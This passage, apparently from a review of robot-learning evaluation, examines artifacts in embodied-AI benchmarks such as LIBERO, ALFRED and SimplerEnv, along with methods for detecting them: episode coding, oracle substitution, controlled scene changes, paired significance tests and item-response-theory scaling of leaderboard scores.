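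Allada and colleagues tested the effect on one task, putting alphabet soup in a basket. They gave a scripted controller only the average positions of the soup and the basket, with no images or instruction. It succeeded in 25 of 30 episodes with the supplied states, but in only 10 of 30 when they spread the soup's position over the specified square. When given the true positions, it succeeded in all 30, so the new arrangements were not harder in themselves. A similar check would help to interpret the CALVIN result.

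An error of a few centimetres in the fixed target point is enough to make the controller fail. On another task, it succeeded in all ten trials with the usual point, nine with the point one centimetre off, five at two centimetres off, and none at four.

Allada and colleagues note that their repair experiment covers one task, one controller and 30 trials per condition, and that they repaired the states themselves rather than using an official release. They do not show that any trained policy uses the shortcut. Successes fell from 19 to 13 for a controller with a learned component, but this could be due to chance or a reaction to unfamiliar positions.

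About a quarter of Jiang and colleagues' fresh states should belong to LIBERO-Object, so they may help answer this question. If their generator spread the targets over the specified squares, the nearly unchanged scores suggest that current policies do not depend on the fixed points. If it reproduced the same points, the experiment did not test whether policies depend on them.

### Do agents with lower standard scores cope better with change?

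If replay inflates LIBERO scores, an agent that does not copy demonstrations might score lower on the standard test but lose less when the scene changes. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on LIBERO tasks to train such an agent from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight reasoning model. At each step, the model receives the camera images, reasons in text and specifies where the gripper should go next, and a controller moves the arm there. Training raised its success rate on standard LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%. The table compares it with π0.5, which learned from demonstrations of every task.

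| Test | Reasoning model (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 74.4 | 96.9 |
| LIBERO-Plus, all changes | 62.2 | 85.7 |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task | 57.4 | 0.75 |
| LIBERO-PRO, new positions | 57.5 | 20.8 |
| LIBERO-PRO, instruction reworded | 73.3 | 95.8 |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects restyled | 60.2 | 96.0 |

The reasoning model held up better than π0.5 only when the arm had to move differently. On LIBERO-Plus, where most changes affect what the cameras show, both lost about the same number of points and π0.5 kept its lead. The reasoning model had its own weakness there, losing 36.5 points when the arm started in a different pose. It also lost 14 points when only the objects' appearance changed, while π0.5 lost about one.

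The reasoning model averages 62.1% over the four LIBERO-PRO tests, compared with 53.3% for π0.5. That lead depends on the mix of tests, because two of the four require a new motion. With more tests of rewording and restyling, π0.5 would have the higher average.

The comparison on new tasks is also less certain than it looks. Tang and colleagues took π0.5's LIBERO-PRO scores from Zhou and colleagues' first version instead of running the model themselves, so those scores may include failures on the faulty tasks. The reasoning model was probably tested on working tasks, because it averaged 78.9% on the Spatial suite over the original tasks and the four kinds of change. If it had scored zero on new tasks, it could have averaged at most 77.2%, even with perfect scores on the other three kinds of change. If π0.5 did as well on repaired Spatial and Object tasks as the policy in the audit (53.2%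 and 10.6%), its average on new tasks would be about 16%. The reasoning model would still be far ahead on new tasks, but its overall lead on LIBERO-PRO would shrink from about nine points to five.

Tang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 repeats the motions it was shown, while their model reasons about the request and the scene. The controller may also contribute, because it works out a new arm movement for every position the model specifies. The two agents differ in size, training and controls, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

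A model can score low on the standard benchmark and still not be robust. The original OpenVLA averages about 76% on standard LIBERO, close to the reasoning model, but only 15.6% on LIBERO-Plus. The reasoning model scored lower partly for a reason unrelated to replay: it ran out of room for text and images before the end of 19% of Goal episodes and 33% of Long episodes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% on standard LIBERO under the same protocol without any LIBERO training, so it had no demonstrated motions to replay. Tang and colleagues did not report its scores on the changed versions.

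## Finding artifacts through error analysis and controlled changes

Many causes can produce the same success rate, so finding an artifact takes more than comparing scores. Researchers can read individual episodes to identify possible problems, and test for them by changing one part of the agent or the task and measuring the effect.

### Coding a sample of episodes

In error coding, people assign causes from a fixed list to a sample of episodes. A sound procedure has five steps:

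1. Draw episodes at random, from successes as well as failures.
2. Write the categories, with an example of each, before coding. Try them on a few episodes outside the sample, then leave them alone.
3. Have two people code the same episodes without seeing each other's labels.
4. Mark every cause that applies to an episode, and note which fault came first.
5. Calculate how often the coders agreed, and only then settle their disagreements.

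Random sampling keeps researchers from picking the most striking failures, which may be rare. ALFRED has several directives for each demonstration, so the researcher should sample demonstrations first and then one directive for each. Otherwise, a single faulty demonstration can count several times. When the study compares agents, the coders should not know which agent they are watching. In *SC3-Eval* (2026), which tests robot policies in generated video, the annotators worked from files with no source labels.

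The fourth step matters because one fault often causes others. An agent that misreads "tomato" as "potato" may search for a long time, hit a table and run out of steps. Jansen let a failed plan have several causes, which shows how common each cause is but not which came first. *SC3-Eval* assigns each failed run only to the first requirement it violates, in the order of following the instruction, lifting the object and placing it. This identifies the first fault, but it leaves a weak grip uncounted in any run where the agent also misread the instruction.

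Coders can agree often by luck when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one person label 381 robot runs in which they had changed the scene or the instruction, and a second person label 117 of those runs.

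| Labels | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detailed categories | 73.5% | 0.61 |
| Five broader categories | 83.8% | 0.73 |
| Familiar behaviour or requested behaviour | 90.6% | 0.78 |

In the last row, the coders would have agreed about 58% of the time by chance. Their detailed labels are less reliable than the two-way split, so the main conclusion should be based on the split, as it is in this study.

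Even perfect coding leaves the luck of the sample. Jansen found 17 directives that contradicted the gold plan among 100 failed plans. The 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the share in all failed plans:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.17, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 11% to 26%. The same share in 400 plans would narrow it to about 14% to 21%. A category with no cases in a sample of 100 could still account for up to 3.7% of episodes.

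### Reading the successes

Reading only failed runs can expose wrong directives and overly strict checks, but it misses shortcuts and lax checks because these produce passes. The best policies on LIBERO fail in fewer than 5% of episodes, so someone who reads only the failures skips more than 95% of the episodes.

For each success, an annotator can ask whether the agent did what the instruction required or only satisfied the success check, and whether it had seen the information it acted on. An agent that goes straight to the knife drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen may have been lucky, or may have learned where knives usually are in the dataset.

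*FailPatch* (2026), a paper on correcting robot policies, uses a vision-language model to check successful runs for failed grasps, collisions, wrong objects, long stalls and retries. It treats a success as reliable only if the run has none of these. This can catch lucky successes, but not a policy that ignores its instruction and smoothly picks up the usual object, because that run looks the same as one by a policy that follows the instruction.

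Researchers who cannot inspect every episode can start with the extreme cases. For the NativeEmbodied benchmark, Peng, Bu and colleagues ran a model five times on every candidate episode (*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, 2026). People then inspected the episodes the model always failed, removing impossible ones, and those it always passed, removing overly easy ones. This is efficient, but an episode can be easy without having a shortcut, and no one inspects an episode where a shortcut works in only three of the five runs.

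### Letting a model do the coding

Models can label far more episodes than people can, but their labels are still unreliable. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on judging 2,197 recorded robot attempts, mostly real ones, from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated. When the evidence is ambiguous, the models also tend to err towards "success", which makes them less useful for finding false successes.

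An accuracy of 77% is especially limiting when the fault is rare. If 50 of 1,000 passing runs are false successes, and a model judges 77% of both the good and the bad runs correctly, it will flag about 257 runs, of which only about 39 are false successes. People would have to check all the flagged runs, and would still miss about 11 false successes.

Naming the cause of a failure is harder than detecting it. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled failures in text-based tasks. Their agreement on the type of failure, measured by kappa, was 0.40 on ALFWorld and 0.23 on BabyAI, even though the calculation included only failures that both models considered central. Human experts settled the conflicts. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) had three language models rate how much each turn of an ALFWorld run contributed to its failure on a five-point scale. Their agreement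 was 0.32 by Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters, and rose to about 0.5 on whether a rating was high or low.

Tests of automated coders can have artifacts too. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark whose designers had inserted one error into each run of a household text-game agent. Three general-purpose models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of 311 runs. A rule that picked the last step with any written reasoning found it in 99.7%, because the method of inserting errors left the later steps without reasoning. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but when the later steps also contained reasoning, they lost between 31 and 99 points, while the general-purpose models lost at most nine.

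Natural failures are a safer test of an automated coder than inserted errors. On a second benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of inserted errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. The two tied overall because of the benchmark's mix of inserted and natural errors, though the natural failures also came from different kinds of task. Anyone using an automated coder should therefore compare it with human coders on a random sample of the runs it will label.

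### Replacing one module's output with the truth

If an agent consists of separate modules, a researcher can use oracle substitution, which means replacing one module's output with the correct answer and measuring the gain. Min and colleagues did this with FILM, their template-based ALFRED agent. The table gives percentage success rates in the validation rooms.

| Information supplied | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
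|---|---|---|
| None | 24.63 | 20.10 |
| Correct object outlines | 34.02 | 29.35 |
| Correct distances | 26.59 | 30.73 |
| Both | 43.22 | 55.05 |
| Both, and the correct reading of the directive | 47.44 | 62.48 |

In new rooms, correct outlines raise FILM's success rate by 9.25 points and correct distances raise it by 10.63. These separate gains sum to 19.88 points, but supplying both raises the rate by 34.95. FILM needs an object's outline and its distance to place it on the map, so in many episodes it still fails when only one is corrected. If correct information never turns a success into a failure, at least 15% of all episodes needed both corrections to succeed. The joint gain can also be smaller than the sum of the separate gains, when either correction alone would make the same episodes succeed.

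Min and colleagues also sorted FILM's failures by cause. They labeled each failed episode with a single fault, the one that comes earliest in the agent's sequence of operations. Each cause's share is a percentage of failed episodes.

| Fault | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Misprocessed directive | 18.53 | 24.54 |
| Object not found | 23.30 | 26.07 |
| Object in a closed container | 18.44 | 16.16 |
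| Failed interaction | 6.96 | 8.54 |
| Collisions | 6.96 | 11.00 |
| Other | 25.81 | 13.69 |

FILM fails 79.9% of episodes in new rooms, and a language error is the first fault in about 19.6% of all episodes there. Correcting the language raises the success rate by only 7.43 points, even when the agent already has perfect outlines and distances. Most of those episodes would evidently have failed later for another reason, so how often a fault comes first is a poor predictor of how much fixing it will help.

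Some of the 7.43 points may also come from faulty directives. The "correct reading" comes from ALFRED's own records, so when a directive names the wrong object, the substitution fixes the dataset's mistake along with any mistake by FILM. To separate the two kinds of mistake, people would have to correct the faulty directives and rerun FILM on them.

Even with these substitutions, 37.5% of episodes in new rooms remain unsolved. Oracle substitution can only reveal faults in the parts it replaces. FILM's narrow safety margin around furniture was not replaced, and it probably explains some of these failures, since Prompter did much better with the same information.

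A small gain can also have more than one explanation. Peng and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of the objects in each image, and its scores on complete tasks barely changed. They concluded that current models' perception is good enough. But the same model scored 73.8 out of 100 when asked to list the objects in view and their positions, so its perception was far from perfect. Weak navigation may have hidden the benefit of the descriptions, or the model may have made little use of them.

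### Testing skills and sub-goals separately

NativeEmbodied also tests skills one at a time from prepared starting positions. In the navigation test, the agent starts in the corner farthest from a visible object and must get within a metre of it. In the alignment test, it starts close to the object and only has to turn its view until the object is centred. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 63.2% of navigation episodes and 64.2% of alignment episodes. In the search task, which requires both skills, it succeeded in 34.6%, fairly close to the 40.5% predicted by multiplying the two rates. Claude Sonnet 4 completed no searches, although multiplying its two rates gives 10.1%. Search also requires the agent to find the object first and to start each skill from wherever the previous one ended.

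Shridhar and colleagues used sub-goal testing on ALFRED, in which the agent takes over partway through an expert's run and receives the expert's images and actions up to that point. This makes it possible to measure how well an agent handles the later parts of an episode, even if it never finishes one on its own.

Sub-goal evaluation measures how often an agent completes a sub-goal after an expert has carried out the earlier steps, which the agent must carry out itself in an ordinary episode. The expert has already found the object, approached it from a workable angle and avoided mistakes. Its earlier steps can also reveal what the task is, as in ALFRED's heating sub-goals. Starting the same sub-goal from states that the agent reached by itself would show how much the expert's steps help.

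An average over sub-goals can also hide which sub-goal determines whether an episode succeeds. Heating tasks usually have three more steps than simple placing tasks, yet in new rooms FILM succeeded in 23.02% of heating episodes and 16.03% of placing episodes. Min and colleagues suggest that success depends largely on the first pick-up, which in turn depends on the room and the object's size and type.

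### Attention to the current instruction

Another approach is to look inside the model. ALFRED records which step-by-step instruction each expert action belongs to. Chiang, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Are you doing what I say?*, used this to define the boundary adherence score:

*B* = (1/*T*) Σ 1[*f*(*t*) = *f*ₘ(*t*)]

At time step *t*, *f*(*t*) is the instruction that the expert is carrying out, and *f*ₘ(*t*) is the instruction containing the word with the highest attention weight. The bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if not, and *T* is the number of time steps. A second version replaces attention with the gradient, which measures how much a small change to a word would affect the model's error in predicting the action.

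| | Attention score, familiar rooms | Attention score, new rooms | Success, familiar rooms (%) | Success, new rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.29 | 0.33 | – | – |
| First ALFRED baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| MOCA | 0.45 | 0.44 | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| MOCA, attention forced to the correct instruction | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.2 | 0.5 |

In familiar rooms, MOCA attended to the current instruction less often than the baseline but completed about five times as many tasks. In new rooms, MOCA had the higher attention score because the baseline's score fell almost to chance. On the gradient version of the score, both models were close to chance in new rooms, at 0.36 for the baseline and 0.35 for MOCA.

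Forcing MOCA's attention onto the correct instruction cut its success in familiar rooms by two thirds. Chiang and colleagues trained their versions for fewer steps than the original, but this explains little of the drop, because another version with equally short training still reached 16.6%. They then trained MOCA to keep track of its place in the instructions. This raised the attention score to 0.78 in familiar rooms and 0.72 in new ones, but success rose by only 0.3 points (two or three episodes) and 0.1 points (one episode). These gains only weakly support their conclusion that better alignment improves performance.

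Attention is a poor measure of grounding. An agent may need to look ahead in the instructions to know when the current step is finished. The network also mixes information between neighbouring words before it assigns attention, so a word in one instruction can carry information from the next. Even a perfect score would show only that the model tracks its position in the instructions, which a blind agent could do by counting its actions, without connecting any word to an object.

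Changing a model's internal state and observing its behavior gives stronger evidence. Chen, Hou and colleagues replaced the part of π0.5's internal state that guides its actions with a state from another task. The arm then ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, which shows that the state influences where the arm goes. But the replacement included visual information as well as the instruction, and the policy never completed the other task.

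### Designing a controlled change

A controlled test changes one factor and keeps the rest of the episode the same. The researcher must know in advance whether the change should alter the correct action. New wording or a new colour usually does not, but swapping two objects does. Chen, Hou and colleagues report results for these two kinds of change separately, because a policy that has memorized a motion can pass every test in which the correct action stays the same. On LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 scored between 67% and 99% when the correct action stayed the same and between 9% and 53% when it changed.

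The altered task also has to be possible, and the agent has to receive the change. LIBERO-PRO's software had been giving policies the old instructions. After correcting it, Chen, Hou and colleagues wrote a simple controller that read the new instruction and had access to the true position of every object. The controller succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes of the new tasks in the Object suite, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%. The tasks were therefore feasible, so π0.5's failures needed another explanation.

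A controlled change must also be visible to the agent. When Chen, Hou and colleagues added training scenes mirrored from front to back, a policy's success in ordinary scenes fell from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes required different actions but looked much like the originals in the camera images. A test with the same flaw would penalize an agent for missing a difference it could hardly see.

Finally, the researcher should rerun the original condition on the same machine as the changed one, with the same software, starting states and random seeds. A published score may come from a different simulator version or different settings, so the gap between it and a new score may not be due to the change alone. With matched episodes, the researcher can also count how many results changed in each direction. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped their recordings to the decisive area, the best judge's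 balanced accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, but 223 wrong verdicts became correct and 160 correct ones became wrong.

The table matches suspected artifacts to tests. In each row, the rival explanation could produce the same result without the artifact.

| Suspected artifact | Test | Result if the artifact is present | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions reveal their answers | Retrain without images | Score stays well above chance | The answers reflect how real homes are arranged |
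| The scene reveals the task | Give another feasible instruction in the same scene | Agent does the usual task | Agent understood but fell back on a movement it knew |
| Objects start in nearly fixed places | Move them within the training range | Score falls | The new places are harder to reach |
| All plans follow a few templates | Make the right steps depend on what the agent sees | Agent keeps the old steps | Agent did not notice the difference |
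| Directives contain errors | Correct them without knowing the agent's results, then rerun | Score rises on the corrected episodes | The new wording is also simpler |
| The success check is faulty | Apply a repaired check to the same recordings | Verdicts change | The repair adds a requirement of its own |

A second change can often rule out a competing explanation. When Chen, Hou and colleagues swapped two objects without changing the instruction, π0.5 usually picked up the wrong object, which now stood in the target's usual place. The policy might have been repeating a fixed motion, or using its camera to steer towards whatever object was there. They therefore moved the wrong object by ten centimetres, and in all nine runs the arm followed it to its new position. The policy was using its camera to guide the movement, but not to find the object named in the instruction.

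## What a leaderboard difference does and does not show

A leaderboard compares different agents, usually by a single success rate for each, whereas a controlled test compares an agent with itself. Papers often present a gain of one percentage point over the previous best as progress, but on a test of 500 episodes that gain amounts to five more successful episodes.

### Five episodes out of 500

Suppose that agent A succeeds in 485 of 500 episodes (97%) and agent B in 490 (98%). If each agent had its own random sample of episodes, the usual test would divide the gap by its standard error:

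*z* = 0.01 / √(2 × 0.975 × 0.025 / 500) ≈ 1.0

If the agents were equally good, B would still lead by at least this much about 16% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

Many benchmarks give every agent the same episodes, which allows a more precise comparison. Only the episodes that one agent passes and the other fails help to tell them apart, and if the agents are equally good, either one is equally likely to pass each of these. A fails 15 episodes and B fails 10, but the success rates don't show how many of those failures the agents share. The table shows the cases with the most and the fewest shared failures.

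| | All of B's failures are also A's | No failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 10 | 0 |
| Only B succeeds | 5 | 15 |
| Only A succeeds | 0 | 10 |
| Chance of a result this good for B if the agents are equal | 0.031 | 0.21 |

In the first case, B wins all five tosses, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. In the second, B wins at least 15 of 25 tosses, which has a probability of about 0.21. The first result is significant at the 5% level and the second is not close. A paper would report 97% and 98% in both cases, so readers can tell them apart only from the individual outcomes.

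Without pairing, detecting a small difference between high success rates requires a very large test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy. The same calculation for 97% and 98% gives about 3,800.

### What two averages can prove

Most papers publish only the averages, so Jiang and colleagues worked out what the averages alone can establish. Their statistic for a benchmark with several tasks is

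*Z* = *L* / √( *S*/(*S* − 1) × Σ (*s*ₜ − *d*ₜ²/*S*) )

Here *S* is the number of episodes per task, and *L* is the new policy's total lead in episodes. For each task *t*, *d*ₜ is its lead on that task and *s*ₜ is the number of episodes in which exactly one of the two policies succeeded. The lead counts as significant if *Z* is above 1.64.

The averages determine *L* but not the sum under the root, which depends on how much the two policies' failures overlap. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest and largest values the sum could have, which give two thresholds for the lead. A lead below the lower threshold cannot be significant, and one above the upper threshold must be. Between the two, significance depends on the overlap, which cannot be determined from the averages.

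For a LIBERO suite with ten tasks of 50 episodes each and a previous best of 97%, the formulas put the lower threshold at three episodes (0.6 points) and the upper one at eight (1.6 points), so a new score of 98% falls between them. With a previous best of 80%, the upper threshold would be 4.6 points. The lower threshold is lenient because the test relies on an approximation for large samples. Three wins and no losses can pass it, although three coin tosses all come up heads one time in eight.

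Jiang and colleagues applied the thresholds to published claims of beating the previous best. They could prove 19.8% of the claims significant on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. They took the previous best from each new paper's own comparison instead of searching for the highest earlier score, so some of these leads may be overstated.

The other four fifths of the LIBERO claims may still be true. Some gaps are too small to be significant under any set of outcomes, but a policy can be better by a margin too small for a 500-episode test to detect. For the undecided gaps, the outcomes might prove the claim if the researchers released them. *Physical AI* points out that an inconclusive difference also doesn't establish that two policies are equally good. Establishing that would take an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference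 that matters.

The shares also do not rank the benchmarks by quality. Jiang and colleagues note that RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 have fewer published results, which leaves larger gaps between scores, and larger gaps are easier to prove.

### Picking the best version

These tests assume that the researchers chose each policy before looking at its test score. Suppose they train 20 versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 97%, test each one on 500 episodes and publish only the highest score. On average that score will be about 98.3%, although no version is better than the others.

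LIBERO has no separate validation set, which makes it tempting to choose among saved versions of a model by their test scores. Jiang and colleagues did this openly with their language-free probe. Its best saved versions averaged 97.6%, while its final versions averaged 95.1%. The difference was less than one percentage point on Spatial and Object, but 4.0 points on Goal and 4.4 on Long. The average gain of 2.5 points is larger than the 1.6 points that would guarantee significance in the example above.

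Some of that gain may be real, since a network can get worse late in training. Testing the chosen version on new episodes would show how much of the gain was luck.

A small validation set can be a poor guide to test performance. Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, added two modules to an ALFRED agent, one that widened its field of view and one that decided whether the next step should be a movement or an object interaction. The agent set a new record in the unseen validation rooms, but the version that did best there underperformed on the unseen test split. Kim and colleagues suspect that this problem is common in machine learning and that people notice it mainly on benchmarks that, like ALFRED, limit test submissions.

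ALFRED's unseen validation split covers only four rooms, so a design that happens to suit those rooms can look like a general improvement. The choice of rooms matters. Of two template agents, FILM scored at least four points higher in the test rooms than in the validation rooms, and Prompter scored at least four points lower.

### Unequal inputs, limits and settings

Two entries on the same leaderboard may have solved different problems because they had different information. Prompter gains almost four points on ALFRED's unseen test when it receives step-by-step instructions as well as the goal sentence, so a fair comparison has to separate entries that use these instructions from entries that don't. Hand-written templates also supply information, because the people who wrote them had already studied which kinds of task occur. An extra sensor supplies information too. Giving FILM correct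 distances raised its success rate in new validation rooms by about half, which suggests how much a depth camera might help such an agent.

Scores also depend on the time limit. X-VLA's published SimplerEnv score is 92 successes in 96 episodes, with 24 episodes for each of four tasks. Since it failed only four times in total, it must have stacked the blocks in at least 20 of 24 episodes, or 83%. When Jiang and colleagues reran the stacking task with the standard limit of 60 steps, X-VLA succeeded in 59.7% of episodes. They explain that several of the policies they reran had published scores from longer, easier limits.

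In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) compared 44 robot policies using public results and their own runs. They also measured how much the same trained policy's score depends on settings that papers seldom report.

| Policy and test | What differed | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| π0 on LIBERO | New plan every 5 steps, or every 50 | 71.2% or 65.9% |
| π0 on one LIBERO task | Older or newer simulator version | 11 or 37 of 50 |
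| SmolVLA on one RoboTwin 2.0 task | Three ways of cleaning up the rendered image | 15, 10 or 12 of 20 |
| GR00T N1.5 on SimplerEnv | Who ran the test | 54.2%, 61.9% or 67.8% |

The newer simulator changed the starting scene of that one LIBERO task and barely affected tasks whose scenes stayed the same. Yang, Goh and colleagues reported the lowest figure for GR00T N1.5, and NVIDIA, the model's developer, reported the highest. The lowest figure has a 95% interval of 44.2% to 63.8%, so chance could more easily explain its difference from the middle figure than from the highest.

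Even the processor can affect results. Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on ten LIBERO tasks using two processors, with the same random seeds and graphics card. The simulations diverged slightly in all ten tasks, and in five the differences grew until they changed the camera images and the robot's actions. Some episodes ended differently. Such effects should mostly average out over many episodes, but a record that depends on five episodes may not hold on a different computer.

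Leaderboards have begun to enforce these conditions. *RoboDojo* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, with a public leaderboard. The leaderboard has a separate track for language models that control the robot without robot training. According to Yang, Goh and colleagues, in November 2026 RoboDojo published rules for that track and stopped ranking entries that broke them. The prompts for some of those entries had contained step-by-step solutions to particular tasks or the success check's tolerances.

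### Training next to the test

SimplerEnv shows how much training data alone can change a score. The benchmark does not restrict what entrants train on, although policies normally learn from BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot recordings. Because of that norm, a high score looks like evidence that a policy can apply what it learned from real images to a simulated scene it has never seen.

Jiang and colleagues used this freedom to remove the gap. The official test has four tasks (stacking blocks, and placing a carrot, a spoon and an eggplant), each with 24 fixed starting arrangements. For each arrangement, a script with access to the simulator recorded five successful demonstrations, with the objects shifted by up to about 2.5 millimetres and turned by up to 15 degrees. This produced 120 demonstrations per task, or 480 in all. They then trained a separate 22-million-parameter network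 for each task, using no other robot data.

| Task | Small policies, successes out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Stack | 24 |
| Carrot | 23 |
| Spoon | 21 |
| Eggplant | 23 |
| Total | 91 of 96 (94.8%) |

X-VLA, which has about forty times as many parameters as the small policies and broad pretraining on real and simulated robots, reports 92 of 96. A somewhat larger network of the same type as the small policies had scored zero on this benchmark after training on the real recordings, so most of the difference probably comes from the data.

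Jiang and colleagues adjusted the demonstration script until it produced a high-scoring policy, because they only wanted to show that one exists. They therefore do not present 94.8% as a fair estimate of the small policies' ability, and they do not suggest that X-VLA trained this way. They conclude that the score cannot be used to distinguish a policy that generalizes from one that practised on nearly the same arrangements.

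They propose that benchmark organizers either restrict the training data or ask entrants to report how similar their training data is to the test data. The second option is easier to adopt but depends on honest and complete answers, which will be hard to get for commercial models with secret training data.

### When the order changes

Like flawed episodes, any artifact reorders two agents only if it helps the weaker one more, by a margin larger than the gap that would otherwise separate them. When scores are close, a small difference in how much it helps each agent is enough.

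In several of the published tests, scores fell sharply but the policies' ranking stayed the same. On CALVIN, all three policies kept their ranking when Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks. On the SimplerEnv stacking task, four policies kept their ranking under two of the three changes. Under the third, the bottom two swapped, with 1.4 points between them. Song and colleagues' repairs to faulty success checks also left the ranking unchanged on three suites.

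These results are only partly reassuring. Three policies in random order would match a given ranking one time in six, and most of the policies in these tests had very different scores to begin with. They had also all learned by imitating demonstrations, so the artifacts affected them all similarly.

Reversals are larger when the agents differ more. π0.5, which was trained on LIBERO's demonstrations, leads Tang and colleagues' reasoning model by 22 points on the standard test but trails it by 37 points when the objects start in different positions. Correcting the answers in the BIRD database benchmark moved models five places on average. A ranking is therefore most reliable among agents of the same kind with clearly different scores, and least reliable when a new type of agent joins the leaderboard.

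### Several benchmarks on one scale

If a policy has adapted to one benchmark, its results on others should show it. But few policies are tested on the same set of benchmarks, and a score of 80% on an easy one may reflect less ability than 40% on a hard one. Educational testing has the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil together.

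Yang, Goh and colleagues applied it to LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo, with 395,092 trials in all. Their model is

log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = (μ + γ − β) / 173.7

*P* is the policy's expected score on a task, μ is its general capability, and β is the task's difficulty. The offset γ accounts for a policy doing better or worse on one benchmark than its general capability predicts. The constant puts μ, β and γ on the Elo scale used in chess, so a policy rated 400 points above a task should score 91% on it.

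On this scale, going from 97% to 98% on a task is a gain of about 72 points, and going from 60% to 70% is a gain of about 77. The two gains are almost equal, but by the calculation in *Physical AI*, detecting the first takes more than ten times as many episodes. A small gap near 100% can reflect a real difference in ability that the benchmark is badly suited to measure.

OpenVLA-OFT is the clearest case of a policy fitted to one benchmark. It succeeds in 97% of LIBERO trials but ranks 38th of 44 in general capability, and its level on LIBERO is 657 points above its level on RoboDojo. Yang, Goh and colleagues hid its LIBERO results and predicted a 58% success rate from its RoboDojo results. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning for LIBERO.

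LIBERO scores generally predict RoboTwin 2.0 scores poorly. For eight policies with results on both, predicting the RoboTwin score from LIBERO gave an average error of 12.9 points, while guessing the average RoboTwin score of the other policies gave an error of 10.1 points. LIBERO scores did help predict scores on SimplerEnv, which also uses a single arm. There, they cut the error from 15.5 points to 8.3.

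Randomizing the scenes made every RoboTwin task harder and also changed how the policies ranked. FastWAM lost 612 more points than a group of reference policies, while GigaBrain-0.7 lost 421 fewer than that group.

The combined scale also has weaknesses. The top three policies' intervals overlap. The first-place policy has run only on RoboDojo, so the scale relies on an assumption about how much of its lead would carry over to other benchmarks. The model also treats versions fine-tuned for different benchmarks as one policy. In a test that hid a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from the rest, the model's average error was 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 for guessing the average. A simpler model that used only benchmark averages did slightly better, at 6.4.

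Item response theory does not identify artifacts by itself. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that an estimated difficulty can absorb a task's feasibility, the strictness of its check and how familiar it is. An impossible episode looks very hard, and one with a shortcut looks easy. If every policy uses the same shortcut on every benchmark, the model's estimate of general capability will include it. The estimates are more useful for finding odd results to inspect, such as a task that strong policies fail and weak ones pass.

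### Repairs to the leaderboard itself

A hidden test set that allows few submissions makes it hard to choose a version of an agent by its test score. It does not remove artifacts that the hidden episodes share with the training data. ALFRED's test set is hidden, but agents with seven hand-written plans still led its leaderboard.

X Square Robot's *X2Real* (2026) goes further and separates the two by design. The company recorded the training demonstrations in a simulated green-screen booth, while the test varies the backgrounds, objects and layouts, and its software can keep generating new combinations. The best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of episodes under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones. X Square Robot also builds policies, including the one at the top of Yang, Goh and colleagues' ranking, so results on this benchmark would be more convincing if an independent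 organization hosted it.

Releasing the outcome of every episode takes almost no extra work and makes the paired test possible. A public table for EmbodiedBench, the benchmark by Yang, Chen and colleagues, lists results for 11 models on 969 episodes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 55.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51.2%, and anyone can check which episodes they differ on. About 7% of the results are missing, so a comparison should use only the episodes that both models attempted. The table also shows which episodes no model solved, such as putting a pan with an apple in it into the fridge. Those episodes are a sensible place to look for faulty instructions and checks.

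When episodes are slow or expensive to run, as on real robots, a sequential test lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without raising the risk of a false result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents such a test for episodes scored as success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to partial credit and reports up to 70% less testing than with a fixed number of episodes. Partial credit can separate two policies sooner, but it favors the policy that makes more progress, which may not be the one that finishes more tasks.

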